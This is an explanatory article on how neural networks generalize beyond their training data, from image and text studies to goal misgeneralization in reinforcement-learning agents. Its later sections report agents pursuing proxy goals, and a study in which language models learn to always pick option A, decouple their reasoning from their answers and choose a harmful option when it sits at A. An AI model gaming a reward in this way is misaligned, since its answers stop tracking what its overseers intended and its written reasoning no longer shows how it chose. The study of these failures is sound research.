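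They also measured how many test images lie inside the hull of the training images in the standard collections MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They turned each image into 512 numbers, using either a random linear projection or an image network already trained on ImageNet, and kept only 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers.

| Test images inside the hull | Projection, 10 numbers | Projection, 30 numbers | Trained network, 10 numbers | Trained network, 30 numbers |
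|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83% | 0% | 95% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 89% | 15% | 92% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 81% | 22% | 90% | 1% |

Balestriero and colleagues show with artificial data that the chance of a new image falling in the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. It does not help if the images lie on a simple curve or surface within the space of pixels. The circle is a one-dimensional curve, yet new points on it still fall outside the polygon. If every pixel is either black or white, each possible image is a corner of a cube, and no corner lies in the hull of the others. A new image would then count as extrapolation even if the training set contained every other possible image.

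Networks classify ordinary test images well, so being outside the hull does not predict failure, as Balestriero and colleagues also conclude. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) had already called the hull useless when there are more dimensions than examples, and *Over-parameterization* (2022) adds that test images lie outside it only to a limited extent. These results don't show that networks are reliable outside the training support, because the test images come from much the same source as the training images. The support is also hard to use in practice, because nobody can list all the photographs that a source could produce.

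### Drift towards a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied what networks do as images and texts become less like the training data. They compared the outputs with the optimal constant solution, the single output that would minimize training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, this is the share of each class in the training data. For squared error, it is the average target, which is 3 for $x^2$ with inputs spread evenly from −3 to 3. A network that returned to this constant would give about 3 at $x = 100$, where the hand-built parabola network gives 494.

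The study used eight datasets and nine kinds of shift.

| Training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR10, photographs in ten classes | Photographs with artificial corruptions |
| ImageNet, 200 classes of photographs | Renditions in other styles |
| ImageNet, 200 classes of photographs | Sketches |
| OfficeHome, product images | Photographs, clip art and art |
| BREEDS living-17, living things | Other subclasses of the same classes |
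| BREEDS non-living-26, objects | Other subclasses of the same classes |
| SkinLesionPixels, skin images | Patients from other countries |
| UTKFace, faces with ages | Blurred faces |
| Amazon reviews | Misclassified reviews by other users |

The image models were ResNet and VGG convolutional networks, and the text model was DistilBERT, a small transformer. Kang and colleagues trained classifiers with cross-entropy, reward predictors with squared error, and other networks to predict a normal distribution for a continuous target. To measure a shift, they trained a separate, simple model to tell the shifted data from the training data. Its score is 0.5 if it cannot distinguish them and 1 if it always can.

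As this score rose, the networks' outputs generally moved closer to the optimal constant. The trend held for all three losses and for both images and text, in averages over five training runs. Networks that predict a normal distribution gave a larger spread on shifted inputs, as the optimal constant requires, so the outputs were not simply shrinking towards zero.

The score can be high even for a harmless shift, such as a test set with only one familiar kind of training image. The review data are also a biased test, because Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews that the network got wrong. Classifiers are usually less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could bring the outputs closer to the constant.

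The proposed mechanism depends on the features that each layer passes to the next. Suppose a layer's weights respond only to the first of two features. The input (5, 0) then produces a strong signal, while (0, 5), which has the same magnitude, produces none. In trained networks, Kang and colleagues found that the features of familiar inputs mostly point in directions to which the next layer responds, and that those of shifted inputs do so less. The signal from a shifted input therefore weakens in the later layers, and the biases increasingly determine the output. The output they calculated for a signal of zero at a late layer was close to the optimal constant.

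They also prove part of this for deep ReLU classifiers without hidden biases. Training pushes the weights of each layer towards responding to a single direction, so the final output is small if the features at any layer have only a small component in that direction. If the last layer has a bias, that bias depends only on the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. It approximates the optimal constant if each class is as common among those examples as in the whole dataset.

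Some unfamiliar inputs do not weaken the signal. When Kang and colleagues altered digits to mislead a classifier, its outputs moved away from the constant. Adding scattered noise to the UTKFace photographs had the same effect, although blurring them had produced the usual drift toward the constant. The noisy faces received higher age estimates, perhaps because the network used uneven texture as a proxy for wrinkles. A proxy is a feature that accompanies the intended one in the training data but may appear without it elsewhere. If a new input strongly activates a proxy, the network's output need not return to the constant.

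### Using the constant for cautious decisions

A designer can choose the training task so that the optimal constant is a safe action. Kang and colleagues did this for classifiers that may decline to answer. A correct class earned 1, a wrong class cost 4, and abstaining earned 0. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class earns on average

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5.$$

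For a network that predicts the reward of each action, the optimal constant is therefore −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. If its outputs move towards these values on an unfamiliar image, it abstains. A standard classifier learns to predict the correct action, which in training is always a class, so its optimal constant gives abstaining a probability of zero.

On CIFAR10, OfficeHome and the two BREEDS datasets, the two kinds of network received similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the reward predictor abstained more often and outscored the classifier, which almost never abstained, by a growing margin. This comparison favors the reward predictor, because a standard classifier could also be set to abstain when its confidence is low. With these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above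 80%. Kang and colleagues included a classifier with such a threshold, but they adjusted its confidence using the shifted test data, so it serves as an upper limit rather than a practical alternative. They do not claim that their method is the best available.

### How the drift fits with straight lines and rising confidence

The drift does not contradict the proofs that ReLU outputs grow linearly and that a classifier's confidence tends to 1, because those proofs concern inputs that move ever further along a ray. The images in these experiments, such as blurred faces and rotated digits, change in content but stay within the normal range of pixel values.

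The same network can stay close to its constant at ordinary distances and still grow in a straight line as an input is scaled up. The proof by Kang and colleagues assumes inputs of length at most 1. For example, a ReLU network with no hidden biases and a final bias of 3 could produce a signal of only 0.01 for an unfamiliar input of length 1. Its output would be 3.01, almost exactly the constant. Multiplying this input by $t$ multiplies the signal by $t$, so the output becomes $3 + 0.01t$, which is 13 at $t = 1{,}000$ and 10,003 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$.

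Kang and colleagues found similar trends in networks with layer normalization, with batch normalization and with neither, so normalization layers are not the reason for the drift. Layer normalization does limit how a network behaves very far from the training data, but batch normalization does not, because after training it only shifts and rescales its inputs by fixed amounts.

A network that predicts a number drifts towards the average target, which may be far from the correct value. A classifier drifts towards the class frequencies, which lowers its confidence if the classes are about equally common. If 99% of the training examples belong to one class, however, it drifts towards 99% confidence in that class.

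| Result | Networks | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Output approaches a straight line (Xu and colleagues) | Two-layer ReLU networks in the NTK regime | Ever further along a ray |
| Confidence tends to 1 (Hein and colleagues) | ReLU classifiers, including convolutional and residual ones | Ever further along almost any ray |
| Average output stays bounded (Ziomek and colleagues) | Infinitely wide networks with layer normalization | Any distance |
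| Output drifts towards a constant (Kang and colleagues) | Tested image networks and DistilBERT, with exceptions | Unfamiliar content of ordinary size |

The last row is usually the most relevant for a camera in normal use. The first two rows matter if a fault or a change of units produces very large inputs.

### New combinations in text models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary and can't be scaled up like numerical inputs. But text can still fall outside the training support, for example by being longer or by combining familiar parts in a new way. Researchers train models on artificial text so that they know exactly what the training data contains.

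Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Each problem gives a short string of letters and two operations to apply in order. The operations are ROT13, which moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet (APPLE becomes NCCYR), and a shift, which moves the first letter to the end (APPLE becomes PPLEA). The model has to write the string after the first operation and then the final string.

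The models were right every time on combinations of operations that had appeared in training. In one test, the training data contained ROT13 twice, ROT13 then shift, and shift then ROT13, but never the shift twice. The models always got the intermediate step right on problems with two shifts, but only 0.01% of their final answers were correct. Zhao and colleagues trace these few successes to strings such as ANAN, which both operations turn into NANA. Of the 456,976 four-letter strings, 26 are of this kind, or 0.006%. A model that did the first step correctly but always applied ROT13 after a shift would therefore score about as well.

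Such a model would also fit the training data perfectly, because every training problem that began with a shift continued with ROT13. A person would follow the second instruction, but the examples don't require this after a shift. The data allow more than one continuation, as they did for the slope of the parabola network beyond $x = 3$, and training produced the wrong one.

In another test, models trained only to apply ROT13 and then a shift had to apply the two in the opposite order. Their final answers were all correct, since the order doesn't affect the result, but their intermediate steps were all wrong. When the researchers replaced ROT13 with a third operation for which the order does matter, the final answers were all wrong too.

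Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data and is a "brittle mirage" beyond them. They support this with a bound on the expected loss on test data,

$$R_{\text{test}} \leq \hat R_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\mathrm{TV} + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ is the average training loss, $B$ is the largest possible loss, $n$ is the number of examples and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. TV is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The bound adds little to the experiments. For a combination that never occurs in training, TV is 1 and the right-hand side is at least $2B$, which permits any result, including perfect accuracy. The proof also treats the network as if it did not depend on the training examples. A network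 that memorized them and failed on everything else would violate the bound.

Zhao and colleagues report that models quickly learned unseen combinations after further training in which the added examples made up a share of only 0.00015. They call such training a patch that slightly widens what the model has seen. But if this share refers to all four-letter strings, it is about 70 examples. The model could not have memorized answers for nearly half a million strings from so few examples, so it must have learned a rule that carries over to other strings.

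*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) goes further, because its change to the training data still leaves the tested facts out of every question that combines two facts. The researchers trained a GPT-2-type transformer from scratch on single facts and on questions that combine two facts, but some facts never appeared in the combined questions. Accuracy on questions combining those facts stayed near zero with the original training data. When the researchers also presented single facts in the positions they would occupy in a combined question, accuracy reached 100%, but only after long training. Whether a transformer can combine facts in new ways therefore depends partly on how the training data present the separate facts.

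### Longer texts and longer computations

Zhao and colleagues also trained models only on strings of four letters and tested them on strings of two, three, five and six. No answer was entirely correct. For instance, when given IGLLQ, a model returned the four letters TYYV instead of the correct five, TYYDV.

The length never varies in these training data, so they contain no information about how the answer should depend on it. Xu and colleagues had the same problem when they fixed one input at 0.1. Padding the four-letter strings with blank tokens did not help, but regrouping the training text into pieces of varying length did.

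Training on varied lengths can be enough for even a small model to generalize to longer inputs. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) trained four-layer transformers on all lengths up to a limit and tested them on inputs up to three times that limit. On a task based on majority counts, accuracy in the longest range was between 96.8% and 99.8%, depending on the version of the task.

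Architecture also matters, although Zhao and colleagues attribute the failures to the data rather than to architecture or scale. *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) compares an ordinary transformer with one that applies the same layers repeatedly, both trained on artificial sequences of length 4. The looped transformer was significantly more accurate on longer sequences. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) cites a conjecture that transformers can handle longer inputs when a short program for the task exists in RASP, a programming language modelled on what transformers compute. The conjecture resembles the condition that a network's structure should suit its target.

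Another approach lengthens the computation but keeps each step to a size seen in training. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) describes a model trained to carry out programs in a small language called MicroPy, one step at a time. The test programs needed up to 7,552 lines of working, about 60 times the limit in training. A method called PENCIL avoids carrying all the earlier working forward, so the model never receives more than 4,096 tokens at once. A graph network can similarly repeat the same addition and minimum on a larger map.

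### Small models and broad pretraining

Sean Goedecke objects on his blog that the models in the chain-of-thought study are too small and that its task is computation, not reasoning. He argues that reasoning involves choosing between options and backtracking after a mistake, and that changing letters by a fixed rule offers no opportunity for either.

Zhao and colleagues partly answered the objection about size in the revised version of their study. They trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters from scratch and found the same pattern of failure. They also fine-tuned two existing language models, continuing the training of each on the letter problems. On new combinations, LLaMA3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, got 8.52% entirely right, and Qwen3-14B, with 14 billion, got 0.01%. When the fine-tuning problems all had two steps, both models failed on problems with one step and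 almost always failed on problems with three.

However, the 3-billion-parameter model was trained only on letter problems, just like the smallest one, so its greater size did not come with broader training. The two existing models had been trained on a great deal of other text, but they were then fine-tuned for 24,000 updates of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples of one narrow kind. This may have trained them to ignore instructions that never varied. The experiment does not test what such a model would do if a user explained the two operations in a prompt.

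Broad pretraining could help by putting more inputs inside the support and by varying things that a narrow dataset holds fixed, such as text length or the order of instructions. The controlled experiments support the second effect on a small scale, since regrouping text improved results on new lengths and repositioning facts made new combinations possible. They do not show how far the benefit extends in a large commercial model. Zhao and colleagues note that the training data of such models are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a correct answer to an unusual question required going beyond the data.

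Even when the source of the text is known, it can be hard to say where the support ends in practice, because some texts are possible but very unlikely, like extreme values of a normal distribution. With no limit on program size, the generator in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* could produce any finite program, but it would almost never produce one as long as those in the test.

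## Experiments in which a trained system pursues the wrong goal

Systems that choose actions can fail in a way that looks purposeful, unlike an image classifier whose output moves towards the class frequencies when a photograph is blurred, or a text model trained on four-letter strings that returns four letters when the correct answer has five. The standard example is a system trained to play a video game on levels with a coin at the right-hand end. When the coin is elsewhere, the system still jumps over obstacles and dodges enemies, but it runs past the coin to the end of the level.

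Such systems are usually trained by reinforcement learning. An agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and sometimes receives a reward. Training adjusts the agent's network so that it collects more reward. The function from observations to actions is the agent's policy, and one attempt at the task is an episode.

### Wrong goal, lost skill or faulty reward

A failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the training feedback was correct and the system stays competent while it pursues the wrong goal. In capability misgeneralization, the system becomes incompetent, like a game-playing agent that gets stuck against a wall. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that goal misgeneralization may be the more dangerous failure,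 because a competent agent with the wrong objective can bring about arbitrarily bad situations, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

A faulty reward is a different problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls goal misspecification. It cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that they were correct, but no better at being correct. That feedback favoured the wrong behaviour, whereas the reward in the coin game is right, because the system receives it only for getting the coin. Applying the reward function to the new behaviour distinguishes the two problems. As Langosco and colleagues point out, a system that exploits a faulty reward still scores highly on it, while a system with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that one system can have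 both problems.

To define "pursues a goal" formally, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path $\tau$ that the system takes. If the system is an agent, it acts so as to earn some reward $R$. If it is a device, it follows a fixed rule $d$ that turns observations into actions. The probability of the path under each explanation is

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d),$$

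where $\eta_{\text{agt}}$ and $\eta_{\text{dev}}$ are prior probabilities for the possible rewards and rules. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average over its paths.

They checked this definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The devices react only to the kind of square directly in front of them, so they are unlikely to walk straight to a distant square. When a walker goes to the goal's old position after the goal has moved, the test gives a probability of 0.9999 that the walker is an agent. The probability is 0.067 for a walker that has memorized one route and wanders at random when it starts elsewhere. A walker that always finds the real goal also gets 0.9999, which is why the definition also requires low reward.

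The researchers scripted these paths, so the check shows only that the test can tell clear cases apart. They concede that it is hard to choose a useful prior over rewards and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable as environments get larger. For their trained game-playing agents, they instead propose a plausible proxy and compare it with the observed behaviour.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that misgeneralization is possible when two settings of a system's parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, both perform well in training but behave differently at test time. Inductive bias and chance, such as the random starting weights, determine which of them training produces.

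Their simplest example is an assistant that books flights for a user called Alice. It scores each flight as $\theta_{\text{cost}}$ times the cost plus $\theta_{\text{stops}}$ times the number of stops, plus $\theta_{\text{night}}$ if the flight is at night, and books the flight with the highest score. Alice's true weights are (−1, −5, −3), so she dislikes all three. She once chose a nonstop night flight at a cost of 7 over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8. Her weights give these flights scores of −10, −12 and −13. The weights (1, −5, 2) give them 9, 1 and 3, so they predict the same choice. They also correctly predict the other past booking in the example. But if the choice is between a nonstop day flight at 4 and a nonstop night flight at 7, Alice would take the day flight, and an assistant with the second set of weights would book the night flight. Her strong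 dislike of stops explains both past bookings, so they reveal little about the other two weights.

To separate goals from capabilities, Shah and colleagues call a system capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning would make it do the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with the goal of doing that task if it already does the task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system is capable of the intended task in a new setting, but its behaviour there is consistent with some other goal and not the intended one. This definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally.

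Unlike the agent-versus-device test, this definition applies outside reinforcement learning, for instance to an image classifier that detects snow when it should detect wolves. But it excludes an agent that runs to the end of the level because it could not learn to recognize coins without long retraining. The agent-versus-device test would include that agent, since it heads purposefully for the wrong place and earns little. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a later definition that also requires competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and proves that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce such pursuit. For neural networks, the two-set construction guarantees that suitable pairs of parameter settings exist, but it does not establish whether they explain any actual failure.

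### A coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, must get past enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. A program generates the levels at random, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few layouts. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels where it was in a random reachable place. The agents generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end.

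The researchers then retrained agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of the levels. A share of 2%, or 2,000 of the 100,000 levels normally used in training, greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. The original levels had varied in many other ways, but the coin was always at the end of the level.

An agent that runs to the end sometimes touches the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Even the agents that had never seen a moved coin in training reached the end without touching the coin less often than this baseline predicts. The visible coin must therefore have influenced them somewhat, so the failure was severe but not complete.

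Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 100 million levels, a network with memory and a different training algorithm. They tested agents from ten training runs on 1,000 episodes each. The average reward was nearly the same whether or not the coin was visible, so these agents apparently reached it only by chance. The two studies differ in several ways, so it is unclear what made the second failure more complete. Shah and colleagues also found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for agents to seek out coins anywhere.

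Running right and seeking the end wall are both proxies that would take an agent to the end of a level. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents using an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The actor had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to value the wall. When the researchers let agents pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before it, but the actor kept moving right and passed through in all 114 cases.

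### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues found a similar failure in a maze game where a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, the agent went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then placed the training cheese at random within a small region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agents got better at reaching cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but they continued to use location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

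In another maze experiment, the goal in training was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the agent could not use location as a clue. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. The training rewards are consistent with both seeking yellow things and seeking lines, so the choice is goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines.

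In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze to test whether such networks generalize by colour rather than shape. They noticed that the original game shrinks its images before the agent receives them, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time. They removed this difference, and the first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

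Their explanation is based on how a computer stores colours. The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can detect a yellow line in either the red or the green grid, and training gives it no reason to prefer one. On a black background, a yellow gem appears in the red grid but a pure green line does not. An agent that relies on the red grid would therefore go to the gem, but only because the gem is the one object it can see.

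Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training levels. Most preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many preferred the line, though others still preferred the gem. In a separate set of agents, the preference between a green line and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in the preference between a yellow gem and a red line. Part of the apparent preference for colour therefore comes from which colour channel an agent relies on, which is arbitrary and can change when the same training is repeated with another seed. Rare behaviour can also depend on the seed. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

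The result can reverse with other objects. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach one object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then put them in mazes with two other objects. Shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The main analysis covers 108 agents, of which 12 trained on a single object and 96 went on to train on a second one. Each agent faced all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

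Brown and Young also tested whether an agent's choices were consistent. They gave each object a score and assumed that an agent picks object A, with score $a$, over object B, with score $b$, with probability $1/(1 + e^{-(a-b)})$. If A scores 2 points higher than B, for example, the agent picks A with probability 88%. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. In 89.7% of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. Training had not rewarded this consistency, because each training maze contained only one object. Outside their training data, then, these agents acted as though they had fairly stable preferences.

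These preferences also depended on the order of training. Features of the first object remained attractive after training on a second object that lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, that feature became more attractive, and the second object's other feature gained much less appeal than it otherwise would have. Swapping the two stages could change an agent's final preferences significantly, so predicting its behavior in new mazes required knowing more than the last set of training mazes.

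In the game Keys and Chests, unlike the earlier examples, the proxy helps the agent achieve the goal. The agent receives a reward for every chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, and tested them with twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the inventory display in the corner of the screen, which showed keys it already had. The researchers suggest that keys are easier to learn about because the agent comes across them more often than it earns a reward.

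### Longer episodes, a misleading partner and a prompt

A goal and its proxy can diverge even when nobody rearranges the objects. Shah and colleagues built a 14-by-14 grid world with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for collecting an apple and loses 1 for colliding with a monster, but if it carries a shield, the collision destroys the monster and uses up the shield. The best strategy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone.

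The researchers trained one group of agents on episodes of 25 steps and tested them for 200 steps. During the first 25 steps, monsters are almost always present, so always preferring shields is nearly as good as preferring them only when they are useful. After that, trained agents have often destroyed all the monsters. But the agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields, and ended up with more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200 steps. They still ate some apples, so their behaviour was between pursuing the intended goal and always preferring shields. Agents trained on 100 steps did almost as well as those trained on 200.

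The rewards in the short episodes were correct and even informative, since apples earned reward and shields never did. But the short episodes didn't include enough experience of a world without monsters.

An agent can also cause the shift itself. In another of these worlds, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each tree it chops, and new trees grow faster when more are left. With nine trees standing, one short of the maximum, a new one appears with a probability of about 0.29 per step. With one tree the probability is about 0.09, and with none it is one in a million. The agent learns continuously. At first it chops so slowly that chopping faster always increases its reward. Once it becomes skilled, it usually cuts down every tree and gets almost no reward for a long time before it learns to leave some standing. Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization, because until the agent became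 skilled, chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible had both required it to get faster. One could also say the agent has not yet learned how trees grow back.

Many of these cases were constructed deliberately, so, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, they provide little evidence of how often the failure occurs in practice. One exception comes from a system that other researchers had built for a different purpose. Its agent moves through a three-dimensional world and must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes with every episode. The agent receives a reward for visiting the next correct sphere and a penalty for visiting a wrong one. In training, a partner often showed the agent the correct order and then disappeared, so the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route.

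Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it and collected repeated penalties, even though its observations included its past rewards. Over 100 random worlds with five spheres each, it scored far worse than a random policy. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent, which is capability misgeneralization. Doing nothing or acting at random usually earns 0 or 1 in this world, so the agent scored lower when it competently followed the anti-expert than when it got stuck. Training never rewarded the agent for following its partner, but it did include a separate task of predicting the partner's position, which may have made the partner more prominent in what the network learned.

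The remaining example involves no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked dialogues. In each dialogue, a user asks for the value of an expression with two unknowns, such as $j + o - 6$, and the computer asks for $j$ and $o$ before it answers. The researchers then tried expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 random prompts for each number. Gopher generally asked the right questions when there were one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it tended to ask a redundant question. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after the user replied with 6.

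Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking at least one question before answering. All ten dialogues in the prompt are consistent with this goal, though the prompt also included an instruction to give the value once all the variables are known. If the model had simply copied the pattern in the dialogues, it would have asked two questions every time, but it adjusted the number of questions correctly in the other cases. This is evidence against the objection that the model was only continuing a pattern and that there is no need to mention goals.

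### How many telling examples training needs

Randomizing the coin's position in 2% of levels largely solved the problem in CoinRun, but that figure does not apply to other games. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level "distinguishing" if an agent that perfectly pursues the proxy can fall short of the true goal. A maze with the cheese away from its usual corner is normally such a level. In other levels, any behavior that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal.

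Their first theorem explains why a small share of distinguishing levels may not be enough. Suppose the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels is distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the other levels, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If training only finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average, and $\alpha$ is at most $\varepsilon$, it may return this agent. For example, with $\alpha = \varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent loses at most 0.01 on average in training. If 95% of the levels it meets after training are distinguishing, and it can lose more than 0.5 on each, its average loss after training can exceed 0.475. The theorem doesn't show how likely training is to return such an agent.

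One remedy that has been studied is minimax regret training, which targets the agent's worst-case performance across levels instead of its average. An agent's regret in a level is the best possible reward there minus the reward the agent gets. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. If an agent ignores cheese that is not in the corner, its regret is high in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary selects those mazes more often.

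A second theorem states that if a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum, it is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average on every mix of levels from the same collection. This holds because the policy can observe which level it is in, so some policy does as well as possible in every level and has zero regret everywhere. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this optimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on the worst mix, and therefore on every other mix.

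Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training in three maze games, with cheese in a corner, cheese on a dish, and keys and chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. Ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels to avoid goal misgeneralization in the corner and key games, but only about 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, all the minimax regret methods succeeded with 1%. The most powerful one, which edits levels to create similar ones and uses the exact regret, was robust in all three games at every share above zero.

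Exact regret is rarely available, because calculating it requires a program that can already solve each level. The practical alternative is to treat the highest reward achieved in any attempt at a level as the best possible reward. Suppose the best possible reward in a level is 3, but no attempt has earned more than 1. An agent that earns 1 then has an estimated regret of 0, although its true regret is 2, so the adversary gains nothing by selecting the level. In the key game, where agents rarely earn a high reward on distinguishing levels by chance, ordinary training outperformed the level-editing method when that method used estimated regret.

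The remedy also needs distinguishing levels, in which pursuing the goal and pursuing the proxy lead to different behavior. A method that only replays levels can't select a kind that never appears, but a method that edits levels can succeed even when none of the original levels are distinguishing, if its edits can move the cheese away from the corner. Someone must therefore supply distinguishing levels, either directly or through edits, and the reward must be correct in them too.

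Other proposals change the agent instead. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several functions that all fit the training data and asking a person when the functions disagree, but note that requiring unanimous agreement may be too cautious. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that, in agents that set their own targets, better estimates of which targets are feasible reduce both goal and capability misgeneralization.

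### Language models rewarded for option A

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) describes an experiment with language models that closely resembles CoinRun, with the position of the correct answer in place of the position of the coin. The researchers turned mathematical word problems into questions with four options. They trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on 1,266 of these questions, rewarding the models for choosing the correct option and for following a set format. In one version of the training, the correct answer was always option A, and in the other its position varied. They tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answer in random positions.

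The correct answer was always at A during training, so always choosing A earned as much reward as solving the problem, even though every rewarded answer was correct. After this training, the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A on 99% of test questions and got about 26% right, close to the 25% that always choosing A would give on average. With varied positions, it had got about 67% right. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell from 82% to 31% correct, and its share of A answers rose from 26% to 94%.

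Low accuracy alone could mean that the models had forgotten how to do the mathematics, so Mishra and colleagues counted how often the reasoning that the models had to write out was right but the chosen option was wrong. They judged the reasoning with another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and with a simple check that compares the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer.

| Model | Varied positions (judge) | Always A (judge) | Always A (number check) | Always A, then retrained on varied positions (judge) |
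|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11.4% | 42.7% | 28.6% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5.7% | 65.9% | 19.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.0% | 10.1% | 4.4% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.5% | 5.4% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 29.1% | 15.6% | 11.1% |

The judge found that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reasoned correctly but chose the wrong answer in 66% of questions, while the number check found this in only 19%. The true figure is uncertain because the check misses reasoning that reaches the right number and then mentions another, and the judge may be too generous. Both methods show that such cases were much more common than after training with varied positions, when the number check found none for this model. The model could evidently still solve many of the problems.

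The two larger Qwen models mostly avoided the shortcut and kept their accuracy high. Size alone does not explain this, since the Llama model with 8 billion parameters used it. The order of training may also have encouraged the shortcut. The models were trained first to give only a letter, then to give the letter before their reasoning, and finally to give the reasoning first. By the last stage, a model could have learned to choose A without using any written reasoning.

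Some models also chose A more often outside mathematics. On 50 questions from other subjects, the smaller of the two affected Qwen models went from choosing A 27% of the time to 77%. On a question that offered a harmful option and honest work, it chose the harmful option in 84% of 50 attempts when that option was A and never when it was B, so it had learned to prefer a position rather than harm. After 200 more training steps with varied answer positions, some models recovered, but in two of its three training runs this model still chose A on about 84% of the questions from other subjects.

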